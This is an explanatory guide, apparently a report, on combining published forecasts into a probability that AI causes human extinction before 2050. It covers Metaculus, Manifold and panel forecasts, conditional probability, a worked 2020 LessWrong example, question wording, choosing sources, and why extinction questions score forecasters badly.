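# Combining existing forecasts to estimate the probability of an AI existential catastrophe

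## Why a new question needs old forecasts, and the probability rules involved

Forecasts of existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) are probabilities that people assign to outcomes such as human extinction, usually by a deadline. Forecasting websites, betting markets and expert panels publish them. Each forecast answers a question about a particular cause, number of deaths and date, but people making a decision or an argument often need a probability for a slightly different question. They can make a new guess or work out an answer from existing forecasts, which takes elementary probability theory and careful attention to wording.

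The target question from here on is "Will AI cause human extinction before 1 January 2050?", a new question for which no adequate forecast exists. The closest match comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. According to Rose Hadshar's write-up with the institute, the median probability of AI extinction by 2050 was 0.03% among superforecasters and 1.1% among AI experts. But the organisers counted any fall of the population below 5,000 as extinction, and the participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

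The more recent forecasts differ more from the target question. Three are for questions posted by users of Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) covers every cause of extinction and allows fifty extra years. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) has the right cause, AI, but the same late deadline. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) ties the deadline to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans at most kinds of work, so the deadline has no fixed calendar date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has expert forecasts from May and June 2026 for AI and the year 2050, but for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. All of these are possible source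 forecasts, meaning published probabilities for other questions that can serve as inputs.

### Pooling and deriving

"Combining forecasts" can mean pooling, which merges several answers to one question into a single number, or deriving, which works out the answer to one question from forecasts of other questions.

The tournament's experts and superforecasters answered the same question about 2050, so their forecasts can be combined without first converting them from one question to another. Anyone who wants a single number still has to decide how much weight to give each group. That is hard because the experts' figure is nearly 37 times the superforecasters', and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecast.

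The 2026 panel poses the other problem. Its median expert gave a 5% probability to an AI catastrophe by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. Estimating the probability of extinction from this forecast also requires the probability that nobody survives such a catastrophe. This is a bridging probability, the probability of the target event given that the source event happens (or does not). It is also a forecast that needs justification, and it is often the least well supported one in the calculation.

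The usual mistake is to average forecasts of different events instead of using them to derive the probability of the event in question. Averaging a probability of extinction by 2100 with a probability of catastrophe by 2050 gives a figure that isn't the probability of any defined event. Adding more forecasts doesn't solve the problem, since the average of fifty forecasts for a 10% fall in population is still a forecast for a 10% fall. Small changes in wording can also make a large difference. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Most readers would think the two events sound almost alike, but averaging the dates gives a year, around 2081,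 that isn't a forecast of either.

### Where the forecasts come from

Metaculus users state probabilities rather than place bets, and the site combines their forecasts into a community prediction, which Metaculus describes as a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. A binary (yes or no) question yields a single probability. A date question yields a date distribution, which spreads probability over the possible dates of an event and so gives the probability that the event happens before any chosen day. Metaculus also has conditional pairs, in which users forecast a "child" question twice, once supposing that a "parent" question resolves Yes and once supposing that it resolves No. When the parent resolves, the site annuls the branch that did not happen. Metaculus later added conditional questions whose outcome is a number or a date. One date question with a condition in its title,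 Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), is about when the last human will die, and the community's median fell in 2046. Because that median assumes the extinction happens, it is not a prediction of extinction in 2046 and gives no information about how likely the extinction is.

Metaculus administrators resolve questions by the written resolution criteria, which the site compares to a legal contract. The title and background text rarely, if ever, affect the result. Anyone reusing a Metaculus probability should therefore also take the event's definition from those criteria.

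In a prediction market, traders buy Yes or No shares and their purchases move the price, so a price of 14 cents on the dollar is read as a 14% probability. Manifold uses play money, as *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* explains. Kalshi and Polymarket trade yes/no contracts, according to the website Odds Reference. Manifold's users have also built markets with more detailed outputs. For example, *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1* million deaths splits the future into date ranges, and the ranges up to 2050 add up to 36% in one snapshot of this very small market. Nobody who bought Yes on extinction would be alive to collect, so Scrooge McDuck, in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likens such markets to opinion polls. Even so, James Dillard's Manifold market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 had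 814 traders by June 2026.

Panels of experts and superforecasters usually produce medians for a few fixed years, sometimes under a stated condition. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who replied, the median for AI extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Panels can also help identify which conditions matter. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and drew from the interviews 75 questions whose answers would shift the interviewees' views on AI risk. The weakness of a panel is that its forecasts are made at one time and become outdated.

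Small forecasting teams, such as Samotsvety, publish their own AI risk forecasts. A team is free to choose questions that match a given target more closely than a platform's do, but its forecasts depend on only a few people.

Explicit models break an outcome into steps and assign a number to each. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a 65% probability that it would become possible and affordable to build a certain class of advanced, planning AI systems by 2070. Assuming the earlier steps happen in each case, Carlsmith gave 80% to strong incentives to build and deploy these systems, 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones, and 65% to some deployed systems seeking power in ways that do damage on the order of a trillion dollars. Multiplying these gives about 14%. Models of computing power, which Sarma and colleagues review, instead produce probability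 distributions for when AGI will arrive. Explicit models are appealing because a critic can dispute one input and recompute the result.

### Four outcomes, three of them nested

"AI catastrophe" covers outcomes that differ by billions of lives. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) defines a global catastrophe as a fall in the human population of at least 10% within five years, and near-extinction as a global catastrophe that reduces the population by at least 95% within 25 years. From a population of 8 billion, a global catastrophe would mean at least 800 million fewer people, and near-extinction would leave at most 400 million. Extinction means the death of all humans, though in some questions, including the tournament's, it means a population below 5,000.

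The three outcomes are nested, provided that the cause and the deadline stay the same. Every extinction is also a near-extinction, and every near-extinction is also a global catastrophe. Even a slow decline to extinction meets the five-year rule, because the population falls from some positive number to zero, a drop of 100%, in the five years before the last person dies. The same argument works for 25 years.

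Existential catastrophe does not fit into this series. It means extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, or in the philosopher Toby Ord's words, "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". If AI systems permanently held all power while billions of people lived on, that could be an existential catastrophe with no unusual deaths. A war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if civilisation recovered. Even the extinction part depends on wording. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) gives a definition of existential risk that refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", so if AI systems replaced humanity, someone would have to decide whether they count as such life.

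### The rules

P(A) is the probability of an event A. The complement rule is P(not A) = 1 − P(A). If the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2050 is 1.1%, the probability that it doesn't is 98.9%, which includes worlds in which something else kills everyone.

If A is nested in B, meaning that A cannot happen without B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). For example, the tournament experts' 1.1% for extinction by 2050 is below their 5% for catastrophe by 2050 and their 3% for extinction by 2100, as the rule requires. Probabilities are coherent if a single probability distribution can satisfy them all, so forecasts that break this rule are incoherent. The rule also gives a first, crude answer to the target question. In October 2025, the Metaculus community gave a 2% probability to AI reducing the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Anyone who accepts that figure must give at most 2% to AI causing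 extinction before 2050, because the Metaculus event also includes later dates and outcomes with some survivors.

The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the share of B's probability in which A happens as well:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

When A is nested in B, "A and B" is the same as A. The experts' medians therefore imply a 1.1 / 5 = 22% probability of extinction given catastrophe by 2050, and the superforecasters' medians imply 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4%. These figures are rough because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other. The order of the two events matters, since the probability of catastrophe given extinction is 100%.

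A conditional probability also need not reflect cause and effect. In Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, a thinly traded market, the probability of extinction from AI before 2100 was 45% if somebody shuts down an AI system for power-seeking before 2050, and 13% if nobody does. The probability is higher after a shutdown probably because a shutdown would be evidence that dangerous systems exist, not because it would cause extinction.

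Rearranged, the same formula gives the product rule, P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B), which is what Carlsmith's multiplication uses. Adding the case in which B does not happen gives the law of total probability. With T for the target event and S for the source event:

P(T) = P(S) × P(T | S) + P(not S) × P(T | not S)

For example, the median expert on the 2026 panel gave an AI catastrophe by 2050 a 5% probability if AI progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow. Suppose, for illustration, that rapid progress has a probability of 30% and slow progress 70%. The overall probability is then 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 1% = 2.2%. Progress could also be somewhere in between, in which case the sum needs a third term.

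The weights in this sum must be probabilities of the scenarios, so one published figure from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) can't be used as a weight. An institute report presented it as the experts' probability of rapid progress, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the panelists had estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. A panelist who is sure that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer "30%" while being certain that most of the panel will not choose it.

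The second half of the formula can be dropped when T is nested in S, because P(T | not S) is then zero. Extinction, for example, cannot happen without a catastrophe. The second half is needed if S is "AGI arrives by 2040", because extinction before 2050 could still follow from AGI that arrives in 2043. If S has a probability of 50%, and extinction has a probability of 4% with S and 1% without it, the full sum is 2.5%, but the first term alone is 2%.

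The last rule converts probabilities to log odds. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 1.1% has odds of about 0.0111 and log odds of −4.5; a probability of 0.03% has log odds of −8.1. The formula p = odds / (1 + odds) converts odds back to a probability. Log odds are useful because large disagreements between small probabilities look small on the ordinary scale. Moving from 1% to 0.1% is a change of only 0.9 percentage points, but in log odds it is as large as moving from 50% to 9%. Several pooling formulas use odds or log odds for this reason.

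### The order of the work

A calculation starts with a written target question that includes resolution criteria, because forecasts can't be translated to match a vague target. The next steps are to choose source forecasts and then translate their outcomes (from a 10% fall in population to extinction, or from any cause to AI) and their deadlines (from 2100 to 2050). Where a single bridging probability would be a wild guess, a chain of conditional forecasts can divide the translation into smaller steps. Each complete derivation is called a route, and different sources usually give different routes with different answers. The routes must be checked against the rules above before they are pooled, because an average can hide a contradiction. They can be pooled only once they all answer the same question. The final step is to report the result with its range and the bridging probabilities, so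 that readers can replace any probability they reject.

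## An early example: a 2020 risk distribution built from Metaculus questions

In September 2020, *Forecasting thread existential risk* collected forecasts from users of the forum LessWrong of when an existential catastrophe might happen, if ever. Ought, the organisation behind the thread, asked each participant to draw a probability distribution over dates up to 2120 in its forecasting tool, Elicit. Several participants started from their own views about AI, but one started from Metaculus questions, none of which exactly matched the thread's question. A commenter called the result "a nice example of combining various existing predictions to answer a new question". Its figures are long out of date, but it contains most of the steps that a derivation needs, and the forecaster was frank about which steps were guesses.

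The forecaster took two numbers from results that Metaculus published in 2019, probably those in *Ragnarök series* (Besiroglu, 2019). The community put the probability of near-extinction by 2100 at 9.2% from all causes and 7.3% from AI. The forecaster assumed extinction risks of 6% from AI, 1% from nuclear war and 0.4% from biological threats, spread each risk over a range of dates, and combined the three. They warned readers not to treat the result as Metaculus's own forecast, because so much of it was extrapolation.

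### From 95% dead to everyone dead

If AI has a 7.3% chance of killing at least 95% of humanity and a 6% chance of killing everyone, the bridging probability is 6 / 7.3, or 82%. This is the chance that AI kills everyone, given that it kills at least 95% of humanity. A commenter asked why AI would be four or five times as likely to kill everyone as to leave a few survivors (6% against 1.3%).

The forecaster replied that the community gave AI a 9.7% chance of killing more than 10% of people and a 7.5% chance of killing more than 95% (slightly above the 7.3% in the original answer). These figures imply that an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10% of people would have about a 77% chance of killing more than 95%. The forecaster assumed by intuition that the next drop in probability would be similarly small. Applying the 77% again gives 7.5% × 0.77 = 5.8%, which is close to 6%.

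The pattern may not extend that far, though. The first ratio concerns catastrophes that grow from killing 10% of humanity to killing 95%, while the second concerns the deaths of the last 400 million people, some of them in very remote places. An AI system that was trying to kill everyone might well succeed, but a war fought with AI weapons might leave survivors. With a bridging probability of 50%, the AI figure would be 3.65%.

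The adjustment for other causes is harder to defend. Subtracting 7.3% from 9.2% leaves 1.9% for near-extinction from everything except AI, and the forecaster gave 1.4% to extinction from nuclear war and biology alone. This implies a bridging probability of about 74%, nearly as high as the one for AI. The commenter thought the numbers implied that extinction and near-extinction with survivors were about equally likely for these causes (1.5% against 1.4%), but the subtraction gives 1.4% against 0.5%. Yet the forecaster also said that the community's probabilities fell much more steeply between 10% and 95% dead for nuclear war and biology than for AI. The forecaster found it hard to say what followed for the 100% case, hadn't examined it carefully, and advised treating the numbers with caution.

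Later figures also suggest that these two numbers were too high. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post by the creator of the Metaculus series, lists probabilities from September 2023 that give more weight to forecasters with better track records. Nuclear war had a 2.86% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.06% chance of causing near-extinction, so near-extinction made up about 2% of the catastrophe risk. The corresponding figures were 1.52% and 0.07% (about 5%) for biotechnology, and 6.16% and 3.39% (55%) for AI. The weighting makes these probabilities hard to compare with the 2019 ones, but a 1% risk of extinction from nuclear war looks far too high next to a 0.06% risk of near-extinction.

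In the same post, the AI figure was 1.56% in June 2022 and more than doubled over the next 15 months. A later estimate of about 2.6% comes from multiplying three community predictions from the series. In a snapshot from August 2025 or after, Metaculus users gave a 35% probability of a global catastrophe by 2100, on the question that Tamay (2018) posted as *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*. They gave a 25% probability that AI would be the cause if a catastrophe occurred, and a 30% probability of near-extinction given an AI catastrophe.

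The commenter also objected to the forecaster's label for the outcome, "existential risk (100% dead)". The thread was about existential catastrophe, and the commenter pointed out that extinction is only part of existential risk, though a large part, so the total should be at least slightly higher. The forecaster agreed, but saw no way to get the missing part from the Metaculus series, which covers only deaths. The figure is therefore too low as an answer to the thread's question, even if every input is right. The omission doesn't matter for the target question, which is only about extinction.

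### Giving each risk its dates

A probability for 2100 doesn't indicate how much of the risk falls before 2050. For AI, the forecaster used the Metaculus community's date distribution for an AI catastrophe, and scaled it so that its total matched the probability for AI. In symbols:

P(AI extinction before year t) = 6% × G(t)

Here G(t) is the share of the date distribution that falls before year t, out of the part that falls before 2100. If half of that part fell before 2050, the answer to the target question would be 3%. (The half is only an illustration.)

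This calculation assumes that people die out as soon as the catastrophe occurs, though a catastrophe in 2048 might not kill the last survivor until 2055. It also assumes that early and late catastrophes are equally likely to kill everyone. If the AI systems of 2090 would be better able to kill everyone than those of 2040, the calculation assigns too much of the 6% to the years before 2050.

For nuclear war, the forecaster took the dates from a Metaculus forecast of war between great powers, calling it a rough proxy. The match is imperfect because a great-power war could stay non-nuclear, and a nuclear war could begin between smaller states. Any resulting error affects only the timing, since the total probability stays at 1%. For biological risk, the forecaster had no date forecast and used their own distribution, which they called "uninformative". If that distribution gave every year from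 2020 to 2100 an equal chance, 0.15 of the 0.4 percentage points would fall before 2050.

### Adding up the risks

The three risks sum to 7.4%. The forecaster instead treated them as independent, which means multiplying the chances of escaping each one:

1 − (0.94 × 0.99 × 0.996) = 7.3%

That this equals the Metaculus figure for near-extinction from AI is a coincidence.

The right total depends on what the inputs mean. If 6% is the probability that AI actually causes human extinction, the three risks should be added, because humanity can go extinct only once (leaving aside extinctions with joint causes). The multiplication is right if the causes are independent and each figure is the probability that a cause would kill everyone if nothing else had done so first. Smaller catastrophes, unlike extinction, don't rule each other out. A reader of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* gave the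 example of a nuclear catastrophe in 2030 followed by a bioengineered one in 2060. The choice hardly matters at these low probabilities, but risks of 40% and 30% would come to 70% by addition and 58% by multiplication.

In a technical note, the forecaster remarked that treating the risks as independent "inflates the overall x-risk slightly" and that rescaling the curves would fix this. But assuming independence lowers the total, from 7.4% to 7.3%. Perhaps the forecaster meant that the risks are positively correlated, for example because a great-power war also makes reckless AI development more likely. The independent total would then be too high. In the extreme case, where the smaller threats are deadly only in worlds where AI is too, the right total would be 6%. But the forecaster didn't mention correlation, or describe the scaling in enough detail for a reader to reconstruct the remark.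 Whatever the explanation, the effect is tiny compared with the uncertainty about the 6% for AI.

### The question left out

Metaculus also had a separate question on existential risk, presumably the one about human extinction before 2100, with a forecast of 2% at the time. The forecaster found this hard to reconcile with a 7% chance of AI killing more than 95% of people, so they set the 2% forecast aside.

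The two numbers are consistent, since extinction only has to be the less likely of the two. If all of the 2% came from AI, the probability of extinction given an AI near-extinction would be 2 / 7.3, or 27%. The numbers seem to conflict only to someone who already thinks this probability is much higher, as the forecaster did. But the forecaster believed this mainly by intuition, and the 2% was some evidence against it.

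The choice mattered more than any of the steps about dates or independence. The question about extinction needed no severity adjustment. If the forecaster had started from its 2% and given AI the same share of the total as before (6 out of 7.4), the estimate for AI extinction by 2100 would have been about 1.6%, roughly a quarter of the figure they used.

There were reasons to distrust both sources. One Metaculus user had half-jokingly recommended forecasting the lowest possible probability of extinction, because nobody will care about the score if humanity dies out. A reader of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* thought this incentive was weak, because by 2100 the user would almost certainly be dead or Metaculus gone, so even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh it. The same incentive would also apply to near-extinction. Another explanation for the gap between 2% and 7.3%,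 also from the comments on that post, is that different people forecast on different Metaculus questions, so the two figures may not reflect the beliefs of the same group.

### The shortcut: half of an AGI forecast

Other participants took a quicker route. They started with a date distribution for AGI and multiplied it by the probability that AGI leads to disaster, which two of them put at about 50%:

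P(existential catastrophe before t) = P(AGI before t) × P(catastrophe | AGI)

One of the two participants then added a small background risk from everything else. The other allowed for a delay, probably a short one, between AGI and the catastrophe, and let the 50% multiplier decline over time as people learned to handle the technology. This method needs no severity adjustment, because the multiplier is already the probability of existential catastrophe given AGI. But the result depends heavily on the multiplier, and the first participant said that more thought could move it up to 90% or down to 10%. If AGI before 2050 had a probability of 60%, the risk would be 30% with the original multiplier, and between 6% and 54% with multipliers from 10% to 90%.

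The second participant had based the 50% on the wide range of opinion among reasonable, well-informed people. A commenter who kept a database of risk estimates didn't see how those opinions could average 50%. The commenter put the view at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism, at 40–50%, and that of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano at around 10%, which suggested an average closer to 30%. The participant conceded that 40% might have been better, but rightly noted that the multiplier has to be conditional on superintelligence arriving, and some published estimates aren't. Toby Ord, for instance, gave 10% for an AI existential catastrophe this century but 20% for one when the transition to advanced AI happens. Multiplying the 10% by an AGI forecast would double-count the chance that AGI never comes.

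They also argued about whose estimates to count. Another LessWrong user mostly listened to people who had shown that they could reason seriously about weird futures, and knew of none who put the risk below about 10%. The database's keeper listed several who probably put it lower, including the researcher Ben Garfinkel (0–1% this century), and warned that selecting people this way pushes estimates up. People who think the risk is low have little reason to spend years studying it, so most of the available experts think it is high.

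Ought averaged the eight distributions posted by 26 September 2020. The average gave a 19.3% probability of an existential catastrophe before 2120, with 2040 as the most likely year. The remaining 80.7% covered both a later catastrophe and none at all. The 19.3% covers a broader outcome and twenty more years than the 7.3%, so it should not be read as a correction of that figure. The average also mixes definitions. One participant dated the catastrophe to the moment when it becomes too late to prevent, which could be years before the last death. The eight forecasts were not separate pieces of evidence either, because one participant had started from Ord's one-in-six estimate of total existential risk over the next century, lowered it slightly, and shaped the dates to fit existing AGI forecasts.

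### The assumptions behind the 7.3%

- Outcome: 82% of AI near-extinctions kill everyone, about 74% of the others do too, and extinction can stand for the whole of existential catastrophe.
- Date: extinction from AI follows the dates of AI catastrophes and is equally likely after an early or a late one; extinction from nuclear war follows the dates of great-power wars; and the dates for biology need no evidence.
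- Dependence: the three risks are independent, and each figure is the risk that would remain if the other two were absent.
- Choice of source: the near-extinction figures are better evidence about extinction than Metaculus's own extinction question, and forecasts by different groups of users can go into one calculation.

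## Stating the target question and choosing the source forecasts

Mismatches like those in the 2020 example are easier to see if the forecaster writes out the full target question before looking for sources. The question should specify the outcome, the cause, the deadline, any conditions, and what would count as a yes.

A careless restatement can change a forecast a great deal. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the probability at ">10% within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted this correctly but a few lines later described it as a chance of more than 10% "by 2030". The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) has the same year in its headline. Hubinger's decade ends in September 2036. If the risk were equal in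 every year, a 10% risk over the decade would mean only about a 3.4% risk before the start of 2030. The popular label P(doom), short for "probability of doom", specifies neither an outcome nor a date. Hubinger's original wording specifies both precisely enough to use. Extinction by 2036 is also extinction before 2050, so anyone who accepts the forecast must give the target question more than 10%.

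The target question in full could read:

> Will AI cause human extinction before 1 January 2050? The answer is yes if the last living human dies before that date and this would have been extremely unlikely without AI systems, whether the systems acted on their own or people used them to kill. People who voluntarily took on a non-biological form count as living humans. The question is not conditional on when AGI arrives, how fast AI improves or what governments do.

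The target question includes a clause about people using AI to kill because published questions differ on whether to count misuse. If terrorists used an AI system to design a pathogen that killed everyone, the system would have done what its users wanted, so someone who thinks of AI risk as machines escaping human control might not count it. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* counts only actions that the operators did not expect and could not reasonably have predicted. The Metaculus question about a population below 5,000 is looser, requiring that the event would have been extremely unlikely "but for" substantial AI involvement in the year before it. Metaculus question 1495 covers any catastrophe that results principally from the deployment of AI systems, although its title mentions an AI "failure-mode", which sounds like an accident. The target follows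 the looser wording because the closest sources do. A forecaster who cares only about loss of control needs a narrower target and an estimate of how the risk divides between misuse and loss of control.

The date is ambiguous too. If AI systems took irreversible control in 2046 and the last human died in 2053, extinction would have become unavoidable before the deadline but happened after it. The target counts this as a no because deaths are easier to verify than the moment when rescue became impossible, and Metaculus's question on the date of an AI extinction also uses the date of the last death. Someone deciding how soon to act would care more about 2046, so they should define the target by when extinction becomes unavoidable and expect a higher probability.

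The sentence on non-biological humans covers an unlikely case, but leaving it out can reverse the answer. A commenter on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* noticed that its criteria specify biological humans. If everyone uploaded their minds to computers, the market would resolve Yes. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* instead counts non-biological successors as human if humans became them voluntarily.

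Some forecasts have unstated conditions. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* stood at 5% with seven traders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who considers extinction by AI highly likely, commented that AI would kill everyone in most cases where it killed that many. If he is right, the price covers only cases in which more than 5% of humans die and Manifold can still settle its bets.

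### The candidate sources

Two further sources, both Metaculus questions, connect AI risk to the arrival of AGI. *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend* (Metaculus, 2022) asks for a separate probability for each period in which AGI might arrive. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) asks for the arrival date.

The newest source with a 2050 deadline is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). It introduces AIRO, a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading AI models, and compares the models' forecasts with those of the institute's expert panel, LEAP. Polymarket and Kalshi appear to have no market on human extinction. Polymarket's AI questions tend to cover the near future, like the one in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026).

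All values should come from dates as close together as possible. On Metaculus, question 2513, on whether an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people, rose from 22% in August 2025 to 30% by the end of October. Combined with October's 35% and 27% for the other two Ragnarök questions, these values give a probability of near-extinction from AI by 2100 of 2.1% and 2.8% respectively. A Metaculus page also shows the current values of several related questions, so one visit is enough to collect values from the same time. Most of the Metaculus values below are from 28 to 30 October 2025. The dates in brackets are the lower and upper quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the probability.

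| Source | What it asks | Value | Date read | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamay (1493) | Population falls at least 10% within five years, by 2100 | 35% | 30 Oct 2025 | 413 |
| Metaculus (1495) | AI is the cause, if a global catastrophe occurs | 27%, then 25% | 29 Oct 2025, June 2026 | 433, then 468 |
| Metaculus (2513) | Population falls at least 95%, if an AI catastrophe occurs | 30% | 30 Oct 2025 | 304 |
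| Metaculus | Extinction within 20 years of the population falling below 400 million, if it does so by 2100 | 22% | 29 Oct 2025 | 44 |
| jzima | Humans go extinct before 2100, any cause | 1% | mid-Nov 2025 | about 1,700 |
| lbiii | AI causes a population below 5,000 before 2100 | 2% | 29 Oct 2025 | 76 |
| will_aldred | Humans are extinct five years after AGI | 2% | 28 Oct 2025 | 142 |
| Metaculus | Date of the last human death, if AI causes extinction before 2300 | Feb 2046 (May 2033 to 2086) | 28 Oct 2025 | 71 |
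| Metaculus (12840) | Existential risk if AGI arrives in 2025–29, 2030–39, 2040–59 or 2060–99 | 50%, 28%, 16%, 15% | Nov 2025 | not given |
| Barnett (5121) | Date of the first general AI system | June 2033 (Oct 2028 to June 2045) | 30 Oct 2025 | about 1,800 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people, by 2050 and by 2100 | 2%, 5% | May–June 2026 | not given |
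| Forecasting Research Institute, AIRO | AI catastrophe kills at least 10% of people, by the end of 2050 and by 2100 | 6%, 12.3% | 10 Sept 2026 | 4 AI models |
| Manifold, several markets | AI wipes out humanity, with deadlines from 2060 to 2150 | 12–13% | early 2025 | not given |
| Manifold | Rogue AI causes at least 1 million deaths, by 2050 | 36% | undated | 8 |
| 24/7 Wall St., on Polymarket | Anthropic pauses AI training in October 2026 | 40% | 10 Oct 2026 | not given |

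Some of these values look hard to reconcile, such as 1% for extinction from any cause and 2% for AI alone. Such conflicts are a reason to examine the sources more closely rather than drop the number that looks odd.

### Tests for keeping a source

The wording test compares the source's resolution criteria with the target, one element at a time. A source passes if we can estimate a bridging probability for each difference. The LEAP forecast for 2050 has about the right deadline and cause, so the main difference is that it asks about a 10% death toll rather than extinction. AIRO's deadline is a year later than the target's, which hardly matters. The Polymarket question fails because nobody could justify a probability of extinction given that Anthropic temporarily pauses training.

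Questions with similar titles need the same check. Barnett's question requires a single system that can pass several tests, including a two-hour conversation in which a human judge tries to expose it as a machine. The median forecast is 2033. The experts' median for AGI is 2050 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, but they were forecasting when more than half of their panel would agree that AGI exists. Part of the 17-year gap may come from the different definitions.

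The test of activity is how many people have forecast, and how recently. No threshold is obviously right, but Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100* has two traders, which is too few by any standard. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, a list of such markets, warns that many are not liquid, meaning that a small bet can move the price a long way. A large total can also mislead, because it includes people who forecast once, years ago, and never returned. Question 1493 opened in 2018. It had 413 forecasters at the end of October 2025 and still had 413 two weeks later. Question 1495 gained 35 forecasters between that October and the following June.

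A forecast is stale if something has happened since that should have changed it. The median on Barnett's Metaculus question was April 2030 in February 2025 and October 2033 eight months later. By 30 October it was back to June 2033, according to the related questions listed under Anthony (2020), another Metaculus question. This matters because question 12840 gives a 50% risk if AGI arrives before 2030, but 28% if it arrives in the 2030s. That question also still displays 50% for AGI arriving by the end of 2024, which has passed. Almost all the Metaculus values in the table are more than a year old, so anyone relying on the final answer should replace them with new readings taken on the same day.

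Access to the whole distribution matters because a median can hide strong disagreement. According to lbiii's page, the question about a population below 5,000 had 44 forecasters in January 2025, with a median of 1.0% and a mean of 19.1%. Thirty-five forecasts of 1% and nine of 90% would produce almost exactly those figures. The question about extinction five years after AGI had a median of 1.0% and a mean of 13.2% in October 2024, according to will_aldred's page. Someone who sees only the median would miss a minority who think extinction is a serious possibility. A panel's median can also hide disagreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in two groups, which put the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and 0.12%. A median across all 22 would mostly depend on how many people the organisers had invited from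 each side.

With date questions, the median alone doesn't give the probability for 2050. The upper quartile on Barnett's question is June 2045, so the community's probability of general AI before 2050 is more than 75%, but an exact figure requires the full curve. The curve can also extend past the last date the question allows. In February 2025, 1.7% of the probability was on dates after 2199.

Overlapping sources can look like independent confirmation. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies Barnett's question and its criteria, and its traders can look up the Metaculus forecast before they bet. Its expected year of 2036 is also a mean, which a few very late dates can pull upward, whereas the Metaculus figure is a median, so the two don't estimate the same quantity. The two-trader Manifold market reuses the question about a population below 5,000 from the study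 by McCaslin and colleagues. AIRO's models may have had access to any of the published human forecasts. Overlapping sources can still be included, but two of them should get less weight than two independent ones.

### Why extinction questions reward forecasters badly

Scoring rules are supposed to make honesty the best strategy. The Brier score, for example, is a penalty equal to the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If a forecaster believes that extinction has probability q but reports p, the expected penalty is

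q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is lowest when p = q. But after an extinction nobody is left to receive a score, so a forecaster who cares only about scores they could live to see will ignore the first term. The remaining term is lowest at p = 0, whatever the forecaster believes.

Betting markets have the same problem, and they also tie up money. Suppose a market on extinction before 2050 has a Yes price of 5 cents. A No share costs 95 cents and pays a dollar in 23 years, a return of about 0.2% a year. If savings earn 4%, even a trader who is certain that humanity will survive should pay no more than about 41 cents for that share. A Yes share is worthless to hold to the end, because nobody would be alive to collect the payout. So nobody has a financial reason to buy and hold either side at any Yes price between zero and about 59 cents. The price comes from people who trade for fun, want to express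 an opinion, or hope to resell.

Larger sums would not fix this. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* proposes putting $1 million of liquidity into each of 100 Polymarket questions about AI. A reader asked why anyone would stake real money on a position they cannot win, and recalled people betting against extinction for "free internet points". This is a strong objection to markets on extinction, but a weak one to markets on most other AI questions. For example, the market on Anthropic's training pause could pay either side within weeks. But markets that settle quickly, and whose bettors would be alive to collect, are usually about events far removed from extinction.

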